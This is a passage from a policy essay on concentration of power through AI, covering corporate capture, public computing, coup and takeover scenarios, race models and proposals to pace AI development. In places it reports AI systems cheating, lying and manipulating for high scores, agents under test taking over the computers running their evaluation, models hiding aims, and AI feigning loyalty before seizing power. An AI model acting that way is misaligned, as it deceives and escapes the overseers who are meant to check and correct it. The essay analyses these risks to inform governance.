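All these remedies depend on governments that, according to the critics, the industry has already captured. Birhane and colleagues admit that safeguards are hard to introduce while capture is under way, and they propose organised public pressure in response. They cite a 2021 campaign that helped persuade the US government to support a temporary waiver of international patent rules for COVID technologies, but concede that similar campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries have often failed.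 *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), by contrast, warns that lawmakers who hurry to regulate AI may expose the public to capture, because the experts they consult will come from the dominant companies. A related charge is that safety rules protect those companies from competition.

### The dispute over public computing

The critics disagree most sharply with other reformers over a proposal for the US government to give academics access to computing power and data, even though it sounds like the critics' own remedy. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI led a call for this access in 2020. Congress set up a task force to plan it, and the scheme became the National AI Research Resource.

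Two research organisations, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), urged the task force to reconsider the whole idea. They argued that in the short to medium term, the government could only rent the infrastructure from the companies whose power it hoped to reduce. Because those companies also provide the tools, more researchers would learn to work in their way, partly at public expense. The two organisations wanted the money to go instead to scholarships for underrepresented students and to research on the harms of AI, including work in law and history.

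Their suspicion had some basis in what the scheme's supporters were saying. The critics quoted the Stanford institute's director, John Etchemendy, who had told *Science* that building a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years.

Four of the people behind Stanford's plan, Daniel Ho, Jennifer King, Russell Wald and Christopher Wan, replied in The Hill's *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?* that research was already concentrated in companies and that doing nothing would increase the concentration. They proposed that the government pay for commercial cloud services at first and build a public cloud for the long term. Unlike Etchemendy, they thought public machines could save money, since many universities had found the commercial cloud three to eight times as expensive as their own systems.

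They also pointed out that US government satellite images cost about $600 each until 2008. Once the images were free, researchers used them to study problems such as global warming and urban sprawl, with benefits worth an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion a year. Andrew Moore, who ran AI for Google's cloud business, told FedScoop that none of the big companies thought any one of them should be the sole provider. AI Now's complaint, however, was about the companies as a group.

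The pilot began in January 2024 with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Government Executive, 2026). AI Now's co-director, Sarah Myers West, was still sceptical that spring, according to Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024). By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects and had more than 25 private partners, and that month the National Science Foundation set up a centre to turn it into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the centre with its counterpart in Texas on a five-year, $35 million award (Bruch, 2026). A bipartisan group of senators has reintroduced a bill to establish the programme in law, MeriTalk reports.

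Each side was partly right. The companies became suppliers, as AI Now predicted, but two public universities that have operated national computing facilities for decades will run the service. AI Now's pessimism has held up better for the largest models. The $35 million covers running the centre rather than all the computing, but the four biggest American spenders invested that much about every 22 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Academics will not build rivals to the leading models on that budget, though they may be able to test and criticise those models.

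The figures published so far count only projects and partners, so they don't show whether the programme has made academics more or less dependent on companies. Settling the dispute would require knowing how much of the computing comes from companies, and whether researchers who use it become less willing to publish criticism of its suppliers.

### Whether the argument needs the risk to be hype

People who worry about AI catastrophe often object that critics of corporate capture treat their fears as industry hype, and this is partly true. Schneier and Sanders describe the rival positions of Anthropic and OpenAI on safety as "more marketing than principled concern", and want campaigners to avoid "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence". In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) describes interest in AI safety as hype dominated by governments and corporations, and warns that it may give harmful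 systems a "veneer of safety". Whittaker, in an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, called AI "basically statistical systems that make predictions based on large amounts of data", and shifted the discussion of doom to the people AI already harms.

Some of this criticism has aged badly. The systems of 2026 can do far more than those of 2021, and a system that works by statistical prediction can still cause a disaster. The evidence that companies' concern for safety is marketing is also thin. In a New York congressional primary in 2026, political groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions on opposite sides of the safety question. Schneier and Sanders argue that both companies profit from the idea that their products are enormously powerful. But if both supporting and opposing safety rules count as marketing, nothing a company does could count as sincere.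 The theory also doesn't explain resignations in protest such as Jacob Coxon's.

Some critics in this school take the risk of catastrophe seriously. Schneier has praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about extinction from superintelligent AI, as a sober work on "the very real risks of AI". One can believe that companies exploit talk of catastrophe without believing that a catastrophe is impossible, and the argument against corporate capture requires neither belief. Universities would depend on corporate computing, and companies would set the agenda in Washington, however large the risk. Critics who dismiss the risk give up one of their best arguments, which is that capture matters more if the risk is large, because a captured regulator would then have to stop a dangerous model.

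Their remedies do depend on the answer, though. Schneier and Sanders criticise proposals to pause AI research or have the federal government screen frontier models, and they do not want to slow the technology down. Their position makes sense if the worst that AI can bring is inequality and corporate rule. But a model that could escape its developers' control would be dangerous in public hands too, and a university consortium that built one would need the same outside testing as a company. Breaking up a leading developer might also intensify the rivalry that makes developers careless. Kak's proposal, that nobody should release a system widely without first showing they have dealt with its risks, would be useful in either case.

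## The fear that a few people could seize power

Some people who worry about concentration fear that a few company heads or politicians could use advanced AI to take control of a country, or of much of the world, and that nobody would be able to remove them afterwards. Many of them work at small research organisations that study the long-run effects of AI, such as Forethought. Unlike many critics of corporate capture, they expect that AI may soon do most of the work people do now, and their argument depends on this.

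### Why rulers have needed other people

Some people inside the industry share this fear. In September 2026 OpenAI launched a blog for a new team that studies how a free society could adapt to advanced AI, and the first essay was Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* (2026). Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, thinks that concentration of power is the largest and most serious kind of AI risk in the long run.

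He argues that rulers depend on other people's labour. Governing takes force, which until now has required soldiers and police officers. It also takes officials to carry out orders and taxpayers to fund the government. All these people can refuse, so even a harsh ruler has to keep enough of them willing. The philosopher David Hume made the same point in the eighteenth century when he observed that rulers have only opinion to support them.

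AI could end the need for this bargain. Autonomous weapons could do the work of soldiers, software could do the work of officials, and a state could fund itself from the output of data centres rather than from taxes on wages. Ball writes that people might still vote but lose their influence, because their rulers would no longer need anything from them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this reasoning to economies and cultures as well as states. They argue that institutions have served human interests because they needed human participation to thrive. Once machines do the work better, companies and governments that keep relying on people will lose out to those that don't. Companies that grow rich by replacing people can then press governments to allow more of it, so most people could lose their say without anyone planning a takeover.

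Rulers and companies today depend on large numbers of people. In *Extreme power concentration* (2025), published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Any of these people can resign, leak documents or go on strike. Hadshar argues that if AI did all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would lose their force. A dictator's death might no longer end a tyranny, because AI systems could go on enforcing the dead ruler's wishes. Foreign enemies might no longer end one either, because a state that dominated the whole world would have none.

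### How AI could make a coup easier

The fullest account of a deliberate seizure of power is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar. It concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. AI was far from that level when the report was published in April 2025, and has since moved somewhat closer. They estimate that by 2030 a company could run millions or billions of copies of such a system, each working around the clock. The estimate assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as the human brain does, so it is a rough indication of scale more than a forecast.

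They describe three dangers. The simplest is an AI workforce that obeys one leader. They do not expect this by default, since the public and the courts will want military and government systems to follow the law. They are more worried about vague instructions written in a hurry. In one of their scenarios, tension with a rival power leads a country to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, so the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state. Because the developers don't settle which comes first, the robots will carry out some illegal orders. In another scenario, managers at an AI company require their AI engineers only to obey the law, because further ethical limits would slow the work.

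This danger is the most plausible of the three because it requires no conspiracy. Presidents and chief executives have ordinary reasons to want AI systems that obey them, so they could acquire the means to stage a coup years before anyone considers one.

Hidden loyalty is harder to assess. An AI system could appear to serve the law while secretly working for one person. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about the heads of AI projects, who oversee the making of systems that armies and ministries may later rely on. Researchers have produced models that hide an aim until they have a chance to act on it, but these are demonstrations. A system would have to hide its aim far better to deceive a whole military's testers. The testers would be most likely to miss the deception if the developer had much stronger AI than they did.

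The last danger is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the most capable systems to themselves, perhaps citing security. They would have strategic advice, hacking ability and weapons research that nobody else could match, and they would have few human staff who might raise the alarm. Unlike the other two dangers, this one could arise even if the army and the civil service had not adopted AI at all.

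Robots are a weak point in the argument. A ruler who needs human mechanics to maintain machines and human engineers to run power stations still has to keep those people willing to work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour after mass production, but they accept that robots need significant technical progress before they can match human workers. Their best reply is that a usurper does not have to replace everyone. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene, so control of part of an automated force might be enough.

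Even a successful coup would give the plotters control of only one country. Hadshar notes that no institution today makes all the important decisions, and ruling a state may be far from ruling the world. The gap would be smaller if that state had the best AI.

### Losing influence without a coup

Most of the slower routes go through money and information. In one, which Hadshar calls "outgrowing the world", a company or country gets a lasting monopoly on the best AI and grows so much faster than everyone else that it ends up with nearly everything. No company today earns as much as 1% of the world's income. If one with 1% grew by 50% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, its income would match the rest of the world's combined after about twelve years. Keeping a monopoly for that long while every government watches would be very hard, and Hadshar herself thinks complications make this route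 less likely.

The information route relies on people's growing use of AI for advice. Hadshar describes an invented company, Apex, whose AI is the first to do AI research as well as human scientists. Its rivals are only months behind, and the US government, afraid of China, puts all American developers under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with its main rival, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. Ordinary people who ask their own AI advisers about the merger hear good arguments for it, since the two companies make most of those advisers.

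By 2035 the executives could take over the council but have no need to. The story requires no violence. It is an extreme version of regulatory and epistemic capture, and critics of corporate capture could accept most of it without believing in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). They would probably say that the early steps have already happened.

### Whether one company could overpower a state

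Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting and risk, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that a lead of a few months could matter much more once AI does most of the research on better AI. This is her reply to the obvious objection that the leading developers are too close together for any of them to take over. She agrees that they are only a few months apart.

Suppose the leading company is three months ahead when it fully automates its own research. At today's pace, that lead amounts to a somewhat better model. If research then goes ten times as fast, the same three months contain two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked an audience of about a hundred people, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be at that point. The typical answer in the show of hands was about three months,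 according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian article.

Cotra thinks a lead of that size matters because people will need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. If one company's system were far ahead, no other system could guard against it. The police and the army might have to buy protection from the company they needed protecting from. If the model were loyal to the company's chief executive, it would be as if foreign agents ran the government. Or the company could keep the model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

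The argument depends on how quickly AI improves AI, and for how long. If progress sped up tenfold and then hit a ceiling, the second company would reach the same ceiling three months later, and the leader's advantage would be short and probably useless. Hadshar considers a weak feedback loop of this kind a particularly important reason why power might stay spread out. By contrast, Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. Nobody has yet measured a full feedback loop, so today's narrow gaps are weak evidence of how far apart the companies would be in the period that worries Cotra.

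Competition between closely matched AI companies also does little to restrain a head of government who can buy from several of them or give orders to all of them. Forethought finds that the risk of a coup is significantly higher with a single leading project, but still serious with several.

The other objection is that companies, unlike states, have no armies. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* concludes that a private company is less likely to end up running the world than a government project or an international consortium, because the company's own government starts with far more force and can monitor it. Governments are also willing to use their power over companies, as the Pentagon showed when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models.

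Cotra's scenario gets around this only if the government fails to act in time. The government would have to let its police and army become dependent on one supplier, or fail to notice what that supplier was doing with an unreleased model. Either could happen, since outsiders know little about companies' internal systems, but an attentive government could prevent both. A reader of Cotra's essay who posts as Linch thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies and then control how their models behave.

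If that is right, the strength of the state is a good reason not to fear a company coup, but whoever commands the state could use the same force to seize power. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS in September 2026 that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He suggested some form of joint oversight by several elected governments, which he expected to take years.

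### What the estimates are worth

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a 2026 post for Forethought's newsletter by an author writing as nonplus, tries to estimate how likely the different routes are. The overall estimate, posted in late November, is about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably obeys its operators.

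People who already lead a state account for most of that figure. The author gives the highest odds to an authoritarian country pulling ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, and to an elected leader teaming up with one of the top AI companies. Routes that involve company leaders alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

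The alliance between a president and a company is so prominent because neither partner has to hide from the other, and each supplies what the other lacks. The president has legal authority and an army, and the company has the AI. The remaining checks are courts, legislatures, rival companies, and the people still employed in the army and the civil service.

The 23% applies only if both assumptions hold, so it is not the overall chance that this will happen. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of both holding would halve it to about 11.5%, then consider separately the cases in which AI does not reliably obey anyone. The estimate also excludes seizures of power by groups above the cut-off size, such as a ruling committee of thirty.

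The author describes the figures, which have wide ranges, as a mixture of gut estimates and a model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Splitting a question up this way makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but small changes in the inputs can change the answer a lot. If a route had three steps, each with a 60% chance, the whole route would have a chance of about 22%. At 50% a step it would be 12.5%, and at 70% about 34%. Few people could say with confidence which of these three inputs best matched their beliefs about the politics of the 2040s.

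Experience can't correct the estimates either. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters to account by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford points out that waiting is not much use for forecasts of human extinction. A seizure of power would leave people alive to check the forecast, but it would happen at most once, and a single event can't show whether 23% was a better estimate than 5%.

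*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) criticizes estimates of the probability of extinction, but its reasoning applies to any estimate of this type. It argues that people tend to trust these numbers because numbers usually come from a tested method, which these do not. It also argues that officials who restrict people's freedom owe the public an explanation, and that a forecaster's hunch does not provide one.

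This is a good reason not to base a policy on the 23%. The expert survey that put the chance of a catastrophe from power centralisation at 18% by 2030 does not support that figure, because the experts were judging a much more loosely defined event over a much shorter time. The ranking of the routes is more useful, because the author gives a reason for it that others can check. If governments turned out to know little about what companies' internal models could do, the estimate for company leaders should rise.

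### If AI escapes control first

The estimates set aside what worries many AI safety researchers most, that AI systems won't obey anyone. Christiano thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover by AI itself would be roughly 50%. He argues that current training produces models that will cheat, lie and manipulate to get high scores, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He also points to the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. Someone convinced by this might think the fear of human usurpers is a distraction, because usurpers would lose control of their AI before they could use it.

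Hadshar accepts part of this. People who suspected that their AI was misaligned would deploy less of it, and a would-be dictator might hesitate to trust it with a coup in case it turned on them. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a plotter might not suspect anything, and might use AI that was only pretending to be loyal. The coup could succeed for a while, until the AI seized power for itself. A person in a hurry to take power would also have strong reasons to give AI control of weapons and to get rid of the human staff who might notice something wrong. So misalignment doesn't remove the danger, and an attempted coup could make an AI takeover easier.

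Solving alignment would not remove the risk of a coup, since someone trying to seize power needs AI that reliably obeys. Much of the disagreement between people who fear misaligned AI and people who fear a human coup is about which will happen first. That disagreement affects how to divide money and attention, but it has less effect on what to look for in a model, because an audit for hidden aims could find them whether they arose by accident in training or were put there deliberately.

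### The proposed safeguards

Forethought wants developers to write explicit rules against helping with coups, both in the documents that define how models should behave and in their contracts with governments. It says models should follow the law, and those that do AI research should refuse to build in secret loyalties or get around security. Several independent groups should test whether the models follow these rules. Outsiders should also examine the models, their training data and the training code for hidden loyalties. Developers' security must also protect against their own senior executives, which most companies' security is not designed to do.

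The recommendations for governments are meant to keep any one person from controlling too much. The armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, and no individual should command enough military AI to stage a coup. The legislature, as well as the executive, should have its own technical experts. Governments should avoid merging all AI development into one national project unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

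Cotra rejects simply keeping several companies level with one another, because it is hard to arrange and would tighten the race. She would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls that make it hard for anyone to secretly train a model differently. A third party would check compliance with both requirements.

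The rule about selling internal models would directly counter exclusive access, but it could also put a dangerous model on the market sooner. Hadshar's version avoids this by having developers share the best systems widely when that is safe, and otherwise only with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. Training models to follow the law would stop a general from seizing the capital, but would do much less against a president whose party controls the legislature and can change the law first.

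A leader on the way to absolute power could abolish the safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit this, but think that no one person could remove certain safeguards, such as government oversight or contract terms built into the software. Other safeguards might prevent a good opportunity for a coup from arising. The three also argue that powerful people should want these protections now, because none of them can be sure they will win. That argument is strongest while the rivals are closely matched, since a leader who was certain of winning would have no reason to accept it.

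Company heads do endorse the general principle. Amodei has written strongly against the danger of AI companies usurping power, and he cites that passage in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes in full. Ball writes that no company or small group of companies should control the economy. His title comes from James Madison, who doubted in the *Federalist Papers* that "parchment barriers", meaning written limits on power, would be enough to restrain the powerful. Madison's answer was to set ambitious people and institutions against one another. Ball wants a similar balance rather than the greatest possible decentralisation, which he thinks would let any malicious individual do enormous harm. A leading developer could easily accept this conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong.

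Hadshar warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials to do so. If most of the risk involves heads of government, rules that bind only the companies would miss most of it. An inspector who reported only to the president would offer little protection against the president, so the legislature, the courts and independent auditors would need to see the same results.

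## The case for a few closely supervised developers

Some people who fear an AI disaster want fewer frontier developers and much closer supervision of those that remain. They know that a small group could abuse its power, even to stage a coup, but they expect a crowded race to cause an accident first. Several of them run or work for companies that would survive such a change, so they stand to gain from it.

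### Why fewer might be safer

A developer with no close rival can test a model for another month without losing customers to a faster competitor. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek wrote in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that a monopoly under a responsible developer would be preferable to breakneck competition because it would give society time to understand and regulate the technology. They doubted that existing companies were responsible enough. OpenAI and Anthropic had published statements about safety in early 2023, but both were under pressure to make money and had taken investment from large technology companies that might care less about safety.

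A small number of developers is also easier to supervise. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, because the most advanced models need huge, visible data centres and a steady supply of the best chips. Belfield notes that each of the goods that the main nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. In 2024 a company trained one of these advanced models only once or twice a year, so an inspector could have studied each one. Developers now release models far more often, but only a few companies develop them.

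The remaining argument concerns theft. RAND, a research organisation, grades the security of AI developers on a five-level scale. Belfield (2024) reported that no developer had reached the third level, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, let alone the higher levels needed to stop a hostile state. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help.

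A government can guard one site more easily than five. Suppose each of five developers had a one-in-ten chance of losing its best model to spies in a given year, independently of the others. At least one theft would happen in about 41% of years, compared with 10% for a single developer with the same risk. But a single project would attract all the spies now divided among five targets, and it would keep all the best work in one place. It would need much better security than any of the five to justify the change.

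### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

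A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, a measure of how much it minds a rival's win. At enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose all the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.6. If the leader picks a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up can overtake it by dropping just below 0.5. Overtaking is worth about 0.5 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.32. The runner-up therefore cuts its precautions, and the leader has to lower its own safety level in response. This stops when the leader reaches 0.5, because the runner-up would then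 have to drop to 0.2 to win, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead among *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1), which is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At enmity 1 the leader's safety level equals its lead, so the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The paper also has formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, not even their own. With the same range of capabilities, they give these average risks:

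| Enmity | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Only its own | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | Everyone's | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Only its own | 56% | 72% |
| 0.5 | Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Going from five teams to two lowers the risk in every row. But with five teams that know everyone's capability, halving enmity cuts the risk from 83% to about 67%, almost as much as removing three teams would. Armstrong and colleagues suggest ways to reduce enmity, such as building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

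Adding teams can also make the race safer when capability matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and with more teams, the winner is less likely to be a weak one.

The risk is always lowest when nobody knows how capable any developer is, which is awkward for supervisors. Real developers know a good deal about their rivals, because public tests rank their models every week. If a supervisor published more detail, a lagging developer could see how little safety work it would have to cut to overtake the leader. Private reporting to the government would avoid this, but the public would then have to trust the government.

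The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, and the percentages are not forecasts. They are so high partly because capability has the same range as safety in the table, so a team that drops all its precautions can overtake almost any other team. If capability had three times that range, the risk at enmity 1 with everyone's capability known would be 30% with two teams and 54% with five.

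### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out supervision, which is half of the case for a few supervised developers. Supervision is easy to add. If a regulator could hold every team to a safety level of at least 0.9, the risk could never exceed 10%, whether there were two teams or fifty. In the model, an enforceable minimum therefore makes the number of developers much less important. Keeping the number small matters mainly if nobody can enforce a minimum, or if a regulator can enforce it only on a few developers.

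In the model, precautions only slow a team down, so a team with no rivals would take full precautions and a monopoly is perfectly safe by assumption. Real precautions also require money and staff, which a monopolist could decide to save. Vipra and Korinek note that companies whose customers have nowhere else to go have less reason to invest in quality. The race in the model also ends only once, whereas actual developers release one AI system after another and can learn from each other's accidents.

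The model's most serious omission is what the winner does with its power. A safe win counts as a complete success, even if the winning team uses its AI to take over a country, and people outside the race get no score. So the model can show that fewer teams make an accident less likely, but anyone who uses it to argue for a single project has to weigh that gain separately against the danger of a seizure of power.

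The economist Kaushik Basu points out in Mint, an Indian newspaper, that the only time anyone used atomic bombs in war was when the United States alone had them. Restraint took hold after the Soviet Union and later a few other countries got the bomb. Basu thinks the same may be true of AI. He considers a global tyranny run by a few very rich people a more realistic danger than AI agents running amok, and wants a wealth tax to prevent it.

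Basu's example is only one case, and an odd one. The United States dropped the bombs at the end of a world war, then kept its monopoly for four more years without using nuclear weapons again. A balance of terror also deters only deliberate use. It doesn't stop a warhead from going off by mistake, and there are more chances of that when more countries have warheads. Basu's point is a good reply to someone who wants one AI project because its owners would behave well, but a weak one to someone worried about accidents.

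Vipra and Korinek conclude that neither a race between developers nor a monopoly is safe. They worry that monopoly profits would pay for more powerful models sooner, and that a few dominant firms would have more reason to lobby, which would weaken the regulators on whom safety then depends. They recommend that competition authorities keep the market open to new entrants, breaking up the leading firms only as a last resort, and that regulators impose quality and safety standards like those for public utilities.

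An open market and safety standards partly undermine each other. An open market keeps rivals close behind the leader, which in the race model leads to fewer precautions. Safety standards cost a small firm about as much as a large one, so they favour the large firm. Combining the two works only if the standards are strict enough to make up for the extra rivalry.

### Merging the developers into one project

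Some proposals would replace the companies with a single project. In 2024 a US congressional commission on relations with China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should start such a project, but asks how to make it less dangerous if it does.

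The government might not need to nationalise any company. Under the Defense Production Act, the executive can compel firms to accept defence contracts and can direct the supply of materials. If the project took up all the necessary chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts is disputed.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends seven safety features, based on interviews with experts:

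- Technical staff would report dangerous abilities quickly, and could dissent through a protected channel.
- Both staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, and the project would have to show that it was safe before moving to each new stage.
- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse to let the project train a new model.
- Internal auditors would check how the project manages risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe.
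- Another group would track rival countries and plan for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.
- Researchers would develop ways to verify international agreements.
- The board would limit how much of the research AI could do.

The reporting rules are the most detailed. Staff would report at fixed intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of abilities. Urgent reports could go through a system like CRITIC, which US intelligence agencies use to warn the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

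The board matters most, because the other features mainly supply information or advice to people who want the project to succeed. If Congress gave the board its powers, the project's leaders could not easily ignore it, though a president might still be able to choose its members. Hastings-Woodhouse also asks what happens after the project succeeds, which the race model does not cover. The United States would have to use its advantage without violence, respect its adversaries' sovereignty and avoid provoking them, and Hastings-Woodhouse admits this may be impossible.

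Belfield proposes sharing control among several countries. Under his plan, companies would first have to tell their governments about large training runs and later get approval for them. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that each country enforced its rules, and only countries that passed could import the best chips. The United States, its allies and the companies would then train frontier models together. They would begin with a pilot project, increase the investment if it went well, and gradually merge the remaining projects into it. Belfield argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single company or country.

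Cost was part of the motive for a joint project. Belfield expected the largest training runs to require hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, more than almost any company could afford. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend over $700 billion in 2026 alone, so cost will not soon force them into a partnership. They would need another reason, such as a law or the threat of losing access to chips.

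Merging companies within one country would not end the race with other countries, and might make it more hostile. Suppose five companies with enmity 0.5 became two national projects with enmity 1. If everyone's capability is known, the average risk in the race model is about 67% both before and after. An allied project has an advantage if it reduces hostility, and Belfield's last phase is an agreement with adversaries. Without that agreement, an alliance could look to China much like a larger American project.

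### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

Other proposals leave the companies separate and try to control how fast they develop AI. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A few days later there were 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

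In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that they were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one. Their reason was that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

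Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the three steps he proposed. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

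A second essay, published on 30 November, turned the idea into principles for a US law. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the starting point is that the danger depends on how companies build AI, especially in a world where a sizable number of them can. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the five principles:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used one internally.
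2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

A waiting period would give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Amodei compares this wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. It has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse.

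In the race model, Amodei's law would set a minimum safety level without changing the number of teams. If it works, that makes it a better answer to racing than a merger. He calls the six-week delay very substantial in a field where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is right, no company could keep up a 90-day wait for long unless its rivals had to wait too, which is why he wants a law.

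The law would not bind Chinese developers. The best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public American one in early December, about the length of one waiting period. Waiting would not erase that entire lead, since American staff and older models could continue research in the meantime, but delays with every generation would add up. So Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports and stronger protection against the theft and copying of models.

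The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies a newer race model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, to this part of the plan. The model has two players, and the harm from losing control of AI can outweigh the benefit of winning. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up, which is roughly what Amodei fears from China. In the model, that outcome disappears if the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it gets fewer chips. Yet the September essay had three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about accidents with Beijing, which would be an easy way to make the laggard more cautious.

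The plan has several critics. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down AI is not enough and wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example because it requires the company to stay near the front, which encourages others to race. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told his followers that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. His is the strongest of these objections, because everything in the plan depends on an agency doing its job.

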